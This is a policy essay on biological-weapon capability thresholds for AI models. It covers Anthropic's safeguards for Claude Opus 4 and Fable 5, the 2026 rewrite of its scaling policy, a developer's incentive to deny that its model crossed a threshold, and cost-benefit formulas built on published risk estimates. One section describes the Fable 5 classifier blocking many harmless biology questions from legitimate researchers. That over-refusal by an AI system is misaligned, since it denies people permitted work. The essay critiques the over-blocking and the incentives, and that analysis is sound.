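Anthropic therefore handled doubt in opposite ways at the two thresholds. For known weapons, it applied safeguards because it couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. For novel weapons, it accepted expert judgment that its models were below the threshold, despite considerable uncertainty. That could be reasonable if the evidence of danger was weaker, and the reviewers' agreement suggests that it was. But a company that decides case by case whether doubt is a reason to apply safeguards regains much of the discretion that the trigger was supposed to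 remove. Developers need a standard for how confident to be before acting that is based on probabilities and doesn't change when the result is inconvenient.

### Has possibility-based reasoning returned?

One premise of the 1990s warnings was that an attack could not be ruled out, and developers now say "we cannot rule it out" about dangerous capabilities in their models. For Opus 4 the resemblance is mostly superficial, because Anthropic had positive evidence that its models were getting closer to the threshold. The planning ratio rose from 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 for Opus 4 on the same rubric. Anthropic was also willing to rule out the danger for another model.

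The resemblance is closer when a developer repeats the statement for one model after another. The evidence may have grown stronger with each model, so that "we think it probably can" would now be more accurate, or nobody may have run a test that a harmless model could fail. Outsiders can't tell which happened if the developer says only that it lacks definitive evidence. The developer could fix this fairly easily by stating roughly how likely it thinks the capability is and which results raised or lowered that estimate.

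More and larger trials like the laboratory one would also help. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in success from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Their trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti, one of its authors, says most of the costs are fixed. In his post for METR, he proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the cheap tests that developers run on each model in between. He considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

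Trials on this schedule would always lag behind the newest models, but they could still clear older and weaker ones. If a large trial found that a particular model gave novices almost no help, a developer could reasonably relax the safeguards on any model that did no better on the cheap tests. The restrictions would then not automatically apply to every small model a company releases. The clearance would have to be provisional, since people may get better at using the models, and other companies may build tools that make the same model more useful.

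A developer can easily dismiss a reassuring result because the models were old, the participants were unskilled or the trial was too short, unless it has said in advance what result would change its mind. All three are fair criticisms of the trial by Hong and colleagues, but a developer that would accept them whatever the result can't claim that its safeguards depend on evidence. Forecasters have begun to interpret possible results, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* they associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

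Righetti's schedule also depends on developers being able to correct their mistakes. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the safeguards. A company that plans to publish a model's weights would need the trial's results first.

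## Whether the commitment holds when safeguards are costly

Anthropic could act on mere doubt about Claude Opus 4 partly because it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and, as it later judged, at reasonable cost. It thought one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't provide them.

### Cheap and expensive consequences

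The same finding about a model can trigger very different requirements. The developer might have to block a narrow set of questions about dangerous pathogens, which most customers would never notice. Or it might have to withhold the model from everyone, including people who only want help with their taxes. It might even have to stop training the model's successor.

Suppose again that a model raises an attempt's chance of success from 2 to 12 percent and that a successful attack does $100 billion of damage. If there is one attempt every twenty years, releasing the model without safeguards adds $500 million of expected damage a year. A filter that prevents 90 percent of that damage saves $450 million a year, so it is well worth using if it costs $50 million a year. Withholding the model would prevent all of the added damage, but might mean losing uses worth $5 billion a year.

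Once the filter is in place, withholding the model prevents only the remaining $50 million in damage. Withholding it would be worth $5 billion only if there were a hundred times as many attempts, or five a year. If the filter stopped only 10 percent of the damage, slightly more than one attempt every two years would be enough.

A capability finding can justify a filter without justifying a pause. The filter is worth having on almost any plausible estimate of how many people will try to build a biological weapon, but the case for a pause depends on that estimate and on how much the filter misses.

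### What the safeguards cost biologists

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes it as the public version of Mythos 5, with added safeguards. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), called the range of affected questions "(sometimes comically) broad".

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a question, the system sends it to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. That answer is probably only slightly worse for a school assignment but much worse for a difficult problem in drug design.

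Anthropic set the classifier to block questions that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules that define harmful and permitted content, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In August it announced that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable 5 could now help far more people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or learn biology.

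How much research the safeguards delayed depends on what the blocked questions were about, so we can't infer it from the 85 percent cut alone. Anthropic still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The questions that matter most to researchers are probably among those it still blocks.

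Better classifiers can only partly solve this, because the same request can come from a vaccine developer or an attacker. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Attackers are also rare compared with legitimate users. If 10 in every 10 million biology questions came from someone planning an attack, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless questions would block about 100,000 to catch those 10.

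The obvious remedy is to check who the users are. Anthropic gives life scientists looser safeguards on some of its models through a verification programme. It also restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. This should help established laboratories, but a student, or a small company in a country where Anthropic has few contacts, may find it harder to qualify.

Anthropic's alternative was to hold Fable 5 back until the classifier was better, which it says would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Given that choice, the broad filter was sensible, since programmers and accountants could use the model in the meantime. It also cost Anthropic less, because the company could sell the model while much of the burden fell on biologists. The burden on everyone matters in deciding whether a safeguard is justified, but a developer's temptation to avoid it depends on the developer's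 own share.

### The incentive not to find the capability

If crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards, a developer has an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. GovAI warns that this can give the public a misleading picture of the risk, and Karnofsky described the pressure from inside Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model crossed that threshold. Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve this in time without pausing or nearly pausing. Declaring the threshold crossed would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with "little discernible public benefit". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that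 its models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track.

Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. His testimony is credible because it doesn't flatter his employer, but it also supports the policy change he had spent about a year pushing for.

The pressure to avoid safeguards is most dangerous when test results are ambiguous. Few companies would ignore a trial in which most novices succeeded, but when the evidence supports either conclusion, the cost of safeguards can easily determine which one a company reaches.

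In May 2026 Anthropic raised CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, from giving a team significant help to replacing scarce specialists. The next month it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called that judgment "much less clear" than for any earlier model. It also said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", as *Five Things* reports. Under the earlier wording, from February, it would have been hard to deny that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

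Anthropic would have avoided little extra work by moving the threshold, although the move looks suspicious. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), crossing CB-2 commits the company to extending its existing kind of protections to more uses and advising policymakers on the most likely threats. The LessWrong post *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons anyway. The remaining incentive to move the threshold is mostly reputational, since crossing it would have required Anthropic to discuss publicly whether it met its own, much stricter recommendations for the industry.

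The case therefore somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that assessments are more honest when the stakes are lower. Anthropic openly described a dangerous capability and added safeguards when a formal finding would have imposed little burden on it. But it did so without relying on the threshold, which no longer had much effect on its decisions.

Another solution would be for someone other than the developer to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, so a finding about biological weapons doesn't by itself require a review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request one.

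Karnofsky proposes setting targets that are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for a world record. This is good advice for motivating a company, but the protection its staff can achieve may not stop a state from stealing the model's weights. The company could then keep its promise without removing the danger.

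### When other developers have the same capability

Suppose two companies have models that each raise a novice's chance of success from 2 to 12 percent. If one company adds perfect safeguards, an attacker can use the other company's model and still have a 12 percent chance. If that other model raises the chance only to 8 percent, the first company's safeguards remove four of the ten points of uplift.

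Restraint is therefore most valuable while a company is ahead. It still has some value after others catch up, because some attackers will use the product they already know, and a company that monitors its users may catch them. But a company that pauses for a year to prevent an attack may achieve little if a comparable model is available after a month.

Open models make this problem permanent because a published model stays available, whereas a rival company can add safeguards to its product later or withdraw it. Once an open model provides the same help, safeguards on other models do little to stop an attacker who is willing to use the open one.

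The developer of an open model also lacks the easier option of adding a filter, which is of little use if users can remove it. A developer that finds the capability must therefore usually choose between publishing the weights and keeping them private. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says developers should argue convincingly that their products and any theft of their weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it doesn't mention weights that a developer gives away.

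The problem is greater when a commitment requires more of the developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. That may be true of a long pause, but filtering questions about pathogens doesn't set a company back in the same way. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference, since the company promises to keep its existing biological safeguards whatever its competitors do.

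Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is the AI of 2023, so the company can't cite rival models as a reason not to declare the threshold crossed. It can make that declaration and then argue openly about whether a pause would do any good.

A promise by each company to pause if the others do would work only if every company preferred a general pause to a race. Karnofsky doubts this, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, such promises would rarely take effect, and only a rule that applies to all the companies could help.

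### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's old policy tied each level of capability to safeguards meant to keep the risk acceptable, and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't provide them. The new policy has separate lists, including for chemical and biological weapons, of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
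|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through the product or stolen weights |
| CB-2, novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the likeliest threats | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about RAND's level 4 |

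RAND's level 4 is meant to stop state-level thieves. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for CB-1 but doesn't guarantee it, and it can't commit on its own to meeting the recommendation for CB-2. Its reasons were the collective problem, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the "zone of ambiguity" that made the danger hard to prove to others. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

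Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until it can match them. But both promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not trigger either one.

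Anthropic's policy says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't meet even its unilateral commitments. Karnofsky's 2024 definition of an if-then commitment included a duty to delay whenever the safeguards weren't ready. For biological weapons, Anthropic has kept the threshold and the safeguards but no longer has a clear duty to delay.

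### The dispute over the promise to pause

Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted companies to work harder on safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's early guidance included an escape clause for a company whose rivals were rushing ahead. Karnofsky believes responsible companies shouldn't slow down alone.

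He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. A company may be unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince outsiders that the model is dangerous. He expects that a company that paused during that period would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance.

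Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he says Anthropic had made a promise and should be held responsible for breaking it. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure the weights against state-backed hackers.

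In his essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz similarly argues that people relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes both Anthropic and future agreements between companies harder to trust. Like Habryka, he prefers an open change of policy to a quiet violation later. But he no longer accepts the word "commitment" for what he regards as statements of intent.

The earlier policies mostly support the critics. In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if it couldn't comply with the required safety procedures. The original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version extended the exception to cases where another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. As Mowshowitz points out, the new policy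 lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, even if the added risk isn't small.

Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy, so it can reasonably say it followed its own procedure. But if it can remove the duty to pause when pausing is about to become burdensome, the promise gives outsiders little assurance about what it will do. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, concedes that the company's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and he counts himself among those who acted poorly.

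Karnofsky's defence is stronger on whether the change was wise. If Anthropic was never going to pause, the old promise mainly distorted its risk assessments and misled the public. GovAI reacted negatively at first but came to a similar conclusion, although it thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took those risks seriously, and GovAI doesn't expect a published report to have the same effect.

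Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause some work on Astra is evidence that companies will sometimes accept delays. But that pause concerned cyberattacks and covered only activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, so it doesn't show that a company would hold back a whole model for years.

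### What the law requires

Governments could solve part of the collective problem by imposing the same rule on every developer. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act all draw on the companies' voluntary frameworks. Anthropic says these measures require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

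The two American laws also require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California's law defines catastrophic risk partly by the number of casualties and amount of damage, but it lets developers decide which capabilities call for which safeguards. Neither law requires a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon to have a particular filter, or requires its developer to delay release until the filter works.

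The European Code goes further by allowing a developer that follows it to proceed with a model only if the developer has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. That is at least a conditional duty to stop, so Karnofsky overstates somewhat when he writes that regulation hasn't come close to requiring a pause in certain circumstances. But the developer sets the criteria and makes the initial judgment, so much of the incentive problem remains.

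A law that penalises a company for breaking its framework, but not for writing a weak one, may also encourage the company to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so it can change its voluntary policy without necessarily changing its legal obligations.

Karnofsky expects governments to find it easier to require what companies already do. On that view, filters for biological questions are a good candidate for early regulation, and a much better one than a mandatory pause, because several companies have shown that filters are feasible. He accepts that voluntary policies can't keep the risk low and agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies". GovAI replies that Anthropic should therefore advocate more strongly for regulation.

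Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. That would deal with both the incentive problem and the collective one, at least for developers the law covers. It would do little about an open model from a country without such a law.

### Whether a rule stated in probabilities would do better

A developer that promised to pause if expected damage exceeded a certain level could avoid pausing by lowering its estimate of how many people will attempt an attack. Outsiders would find that estimate harder to dispute than a misleading account of a laboratory trial. The developer therefore has at least as strong an incentive to deny crossing a threshold stated in probabilities as one stated in capabilities.

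Such a rule also wouldn't solve the collective problem. If it limited the total risk from AI models, one developer's pause might still make little difference. If it limited marginal risk, meaning the risk one model adds to that from all the others, a developer could release its model whenever rivals already offered the same help. With ten equally capable models on the market, each developer could say that its own added almost nothing. GovAI also warns that a company that justified a release by pointing to its rivals' behaviour would be tempted to understate its marginal risk.

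Both problems arise under any voluntary rule that the developer interprets and pays for. A capability trigger has the specific weakness that it can require a very expensive response without any way to tell whether the response is worth the cost. Setting several thresholds with increasingly demanding safeguards can reduce this weakness, but the developer still needs some idea of how many attempts to expect before it can sensibly decide that crossing any of them should require a pause.

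Filters and basic security are different because a developer can justify them on a very rough estimate and promise them in advance. It could then wait to decide about a pause until it knows how much risk the filters leave. That is a weaker promise than the one Anthropic made in 2023, but it would give a developer less reason to avoid finding that its model had crossed the threshold.

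## Using probabilities to set the threshold

A developer can use attack probabilities to set a capability threshold. It estimates how many attempts to expect, how much damage a successful one would do and what the safeguards would cost, then sets the threshold at the amount of uplift that would make the safeguards worthwhile. Evaluators then have to measure only a model's uplift, without considering the probability of an attack.

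This keeps the main advantages of a capability trigger. Evaluators don't have to forecast terrorism, and nobody can get a particular model released by lowering the estimate of attempts, because that estimate is no longer part of the release decision. It also gives the developer a reason for setting the threshold at one level of ability instead of another.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

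Karnofsky's criteria for choosing tripwires already involve likelihood, which must be "nontrivial" for damage above $100 billion and "substantial" for damage above $10 billion. He doesn't define either word, but if a substantial likelihood is about ten times a nontrivial one, the two criteria set the same limit on expected loss. For example, a 1 percent annual chance of losing $100 billion and a 10 percent annual chance of losing $10 billion both give an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

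He also wanted safeguards to avert more expected damage than they cost, which he called a high bar. To estimate the damage, he suggested starting from historical catastrophes and asking how the risk would change if more people could cause one. But he didn't think companies should wait for a thorough analysis before making commitments, since they weren't waiting for one before building larger models.

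The first company policies did not explain how their thresholds related to any level of risk. In 2023 a critic of responsible scaling policies objected that they had no risk thresholds, such as a maximum 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity. Suppose a policy requires safeguards once most people with a life sciences degree could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The critic argued that without a limit on risk, nobody can say whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could.

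A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

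They prefer capability thresholds for the final decision because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. But in 2024 they thought companies were mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to. This can make thresholds too strict if, for example, attackers have no access to the model.

Risk thresholds also make dangers easier to compare. A company can state the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths a year, and set the same limit for both. If it chooses each capability threshold separately, it may spend heavily on reducing the smaller risk.

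The company still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, but these vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Regulators can also look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or compare costs and benefits. Few have compared costs and benefits systematically, but Koessler and colleagues think it may be necessary for AI, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits.

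### When a safeguard is worth its cost

The comparison of costs and benefits needs five quantities:

- **N**, the number of attempts a year
- **u**, the model's uplift, as an increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds
- **D**, the average damage from a successful attack
- **e**, the share of the added risk that the safeguards remove
- **C**, the yearly cost of the safeguards, including the value of any lost uses

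Without safeguards, the model adds N × u × D of expected damage a year. The safeguards prevent a share e of that, so they are worth their cost if

N × u × D × e > C

Dividing both sides by everything except u gives the capability threshold for those safeguards:

u > C / (N × D × e)

A developer that is unsure whether its model has the capability has to multiply the expected saving by its confidence that it does. If a model without the capability adds no risk, the developer should act when

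confidence > C / (N × u × D × e)

Suppose, for illustration, that a capable model raises an attack's chance of success by ten percentage points (u = 0.1), a successful attack does $1 trillion of damage, and safeguards remove 80 percent of the added risk. The table compares safeguards that cost $200 million a year with an equally effective measure that costs $20 billion.

| Attempts a year | Damage prevented a year if the model is capable | Confidence needed at $200 million | Confidence needed at $20 billion |
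|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (one every 200 years) | $400 million | 50 percent | Not worth it even at 100 percent |
| 0.05 (one every 20 years) | $4 billion | 5 percent | Not worth it even at 100 percent |

If there is one attempt every 200 years, the cheaper safeguards become worthwhile at an uplift of 5 percentage points. If there is one every 20 years, they become worthwhile at half a point. The $20 billion measure would need an uplift of 50 points at the higher rate. At the lower rate no uplift would justify it, because even a model that made every attempt succeed would add only $5 billion of expected damage a year. A single threshold such as Karnofsky's 10 percent can therefore be too high for deciding when to add a cheap filter and too low for deciding when to start a long pause.

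The formula also implies that evaluators should measure uplift in percentage points rather than as a multiple, because only the percentage-point increase affects expected damage. Koessler and colleagues make the same argument about risk in general, noting that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

A designer who is unsure about N should use its average in the formula. If the designer thinks the two rates in the table are equally likely, that average is 0.0275 attempts a year, and the required confidence is about 9 percent.

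The formula assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. If it does, the designer has to replace N × u with the difference between the expected number of successes with and without the model. The evaluator's task stays the same, because the threshold is still an amount of uplift.

### What "cannot rule out" is worth

A developer that says it can't rule out a capability has said only that it sees some chance that its model has it. Whether that justifies safeguards depends on how high the probability is and how high it must be to trigger them.

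The earlier developer's confidence that its model was capable rose from 10 percent to 36 percent after the model passed a hard test, but only to 10.5 percent after it passed an easy one. In both cases the developer can truthfully say that it can't rule the capability out. If there is one attempt every 20 years, 5 percent confidence is enough to justify the $200 million safeguards, so the developer should apply them after either test, but if there is one every 200 years, it shouldn't apply them after either. The $20 billion measure wouldn't be justified even if the developer were certain that the model was capable.

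Acting on doubt is reasonable when the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the damage they would prevent. Anthropic's decision to apply safeguards to Claude Opus 4 is easiest to defend on this basis. The same doubt is a poor argument for a burdensome measure unless the developer also gives some reason to expect a large risk.

Testing can still be worthwhile when the required confidence is only 5 percent. A developer that starts at 10 percent confidence would apply the safeguards without a test, so a pass changes nothing, but a failure lets it save the $200 million. The model has a 72 percent chance of failing the harder test, so that test is worth $144 million on average. It has only a 4.5 percent chance of failing the easier one, so a developer that runs only the easier test gains just $9 million on average.

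A developer that reports how likely it thinks a model is to have the capability could also report the lowest probability at which it would consider the safeguards worthwhile. Outsiders could then see whether the developer activated its safeguards because of what it learned about the model or because its threshold was so low that almost any doubt would have been enough.

### GovAI's model of lone attackers

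To set a threshold this way, someone has to estimate the quantities in the formula. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides estimates for one narrow threat: an individual or group of up to five people who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti left out states, larger terrorist groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person. He chose individuals and small groups partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to improve their chances.

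His model multiplies six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could get through the rest of the process without being stopped, the rate at which such people would try, the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He made separate estimates for three types of people.

In Righetti's main scenario, future AI systems pass two tests. In a randomised trial, AI help enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to complete the laboratory work, and a panel of security experts rates the attack plans that such graduates write with AI as satisfactory. An evaluator could in principle test both of these capability thresholds without taking a view on terrorism. The table shows Righetti's central estimates before and after the systems pass these tests, assuming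 that nobody adds safeguards.

| Type of person | Number | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Would try in a given year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20 percent, rising to 40 | 0.3, unchanged |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1 percent, rising to 11 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1 percent, rising to 1 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

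The number of people able to engineer a virus and avoid being stopped rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent (90 percent range 0.02 to 1.4) to about 1 percent (0.15 to nearly 13). The probability rises by a smaller factor than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Righetti puts the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion at $8.75 million per life.

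The rate at which people would try was the hardest quantity to estimate. Righetti compared several kinds of evidence, including past attempts to obtain biological weapons and other rare forms of violence. One was the rate at which Americans try to assassinate their president, about one attempt per 10 million people a year. His survey respondents gave answers so high that he treated them as an upper bound.

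His estimate also assumes that graduates and others become twice as willing to try once AI makes success more likely. On a rough calculation from his central values, the annual probability would rise to about 0.7 percent without this change, instead of 1.1 percent, so greater willingness accounts for nearly half of the increase. A laboratory trial can't test that assumption, because it measures how well people do once they have agreed to take part.

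Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Each was asked to spend about five hours on it. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than the model's, with the annual probability rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement supports the model less than independent estimates would, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers. Even so, some of them gave ranges that did not overlap.

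Righetti's range for the added harm is $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. The next table applies that range to the two illustrative costs, again assuming that safeguards remove 80 percent of the added risk.

| Added damage a year | Damage prevented | Confidence needed at $200 million | Confidence needed at $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $8 billion | 2.5 percent | Not worth it even at 100 percent |
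| $100 billion | $80 billion | 0.25 percent | 25 percent |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | 0.025 percent | 2.5 percent |

The cheaper safeguards are worthwhile across the whole range, even for a developer that thinks its model probably can't do what the scenario describes. Whether the expensive measure is worthwhile depends on which part of the range is right. This fits Righetti's conclusion that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction". He recommends targeted safeguards that preserve AI's benefits for science and medicine, and compares them to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

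However, his central figures are medians, and the formula requires averages. When a few possible outcomes are much worse than the rest, the average can be far above the median. If his results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for quantities with a long upper tail, the average number of deaths would be about four times the median. That would strengthen the case for the expensive measure, but the extra harm comes from the extreme outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate.

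### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

In a larger 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the overall risk directly, as the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then said how their estimates would change under thirteen scenarios about what AI models could do, and with various safeguards in place. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the study in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

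The median expert gave a baseline estimate of 0.3 percent a year. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. In a separate scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the median was 1.25 percent. The median in this second scenario fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

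These medians give a rough value for e. Together, the two measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90 percent. At Righetti's value per life, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would do $875 billion of damage, so lowering the annual chance of one by 0.85 percentage points would be worth at least $7.4 billion a year. But a developer deciding on its own safeguards would need to know how much they would achieve without the DNA screening, which it doesn't control.

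The 1.5 percent is harder to use. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If we took the 1.5 percent at face value, we would conclude that the annual risk had already risen fivefold.

A later survey gives a reason to doubt that. After o3 had matched the virologists, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3 percent, the same as the earlier baseline. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different participants and asked different questions. Still, it suggests that people who imagined an AI passing the virology test may have pictured a more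 dangerous system than the one that later passed it. A designer who based a threshold on the earlier forecast could have set the trigger at a test score that indicated less danger than the experts assumed.

The survey also counted accidental releases as human-caused, so its 0.3 percent is not an estimate of the chance of an attack. Safeguards against malicious users wouldn't prevent a leak from a legitimate laboratory.

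### How far to trust the numbers

Both studies rest largely on judgment, and there is little evidence to correct it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the available research, called existing studies nascent, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Larger trials have appeared since, but the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still lists obstacles to measuring uplift, including uncertain biological data, differences between environments and the role of tacit knowledge.

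Forecasters have also made large mistakes about things that researchers could check. In the later survey, the median forecaster expected 27 percent of novices with AI models to complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but only 5.2 percent did. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40 percent. Participants in the earlier study had expected AI to pass the written virology test later than it did. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, we can't fix forecasters' estimates by moving them all the same way.

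Nobody can check an estimate of N in the same way. Public records suggest that the United States has about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true number of people who intend to use it is more than ten a year. He expects uncertainty about intentions to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the other quantities, although governments with private information may do better.

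Even so, a designer often needs to know only whether the estimate is above or below the break-even point. In the illustrative example, the $200 million safeguards pay for themselves if a developer is sure of the capability and there is at least one attempt every 400 years. Two people could disagree tenfold about the number of attempts and both support the safeguards. For the $20 billion measure, the break-even rate is one attempt every four years. Someone who proposes it has to defend an estimate much higher than either rate in the example, or show that the uplift or the damage would be much larger.

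A probability estimate can also look more precise than it is. Righetti's central estimate is 1.05 percent, but the top of its range is 85 times the bottom. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit the uncertainty in such estimates to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Publishing the range with the central figure makes this harder to do, as does showing how the threshold would move if each assumption changed.

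A designer can also look for a threshold that gives the same answer across the range. If attempts happen between once every 200 years and once every 20 years, a model with at least 5 points of uplift justifies the $200 million safeguards at any rate in that range, and a model with less than half a point never does. The answer depends on N only between those two levels of uplift. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed them. A threshold set as an amount of uplift can meet that standard even when people disagree about how much risk that uplift creates.

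One extreme scenario might also account for most of the result. In the sources Righetti used for the severity of epidemics, the average death toll was mostly between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the average fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. The case for safeguards might therefore depend on a kind of catastrophe nobody has seen, and it would then be uncomfortably close to an argument from what is possible.

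Repeating the calculation without the extreme scenario can show whether the case for a safeguard depends on it. Righetti's central estimate assumes 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Replacing that with 400,000 would reduce the added damage from $100 billion a year to $16 billion, of which safeguards that are 80 percent effective would prevent about $13 billion. The $200 million safeguards would still be worthwhile at a confidence of 1.6 percent, so the case for them doesn't depend on the extreme scenario. The case for the $20 billion measure might depend on it, because without that scenario the measure would cost more than the damage it prevented.

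The same check should include scenarios that the estimate left out. Righetti says his figures may be a lower bound on total biological risk, because he considered only one kind of attacker. In a second scenario, where AI or other technology also helps people find viruses capable of causing a pandemic, expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. If a designer removed the worst outcomes but never added the missing threats, the threshold would tend to be too high.

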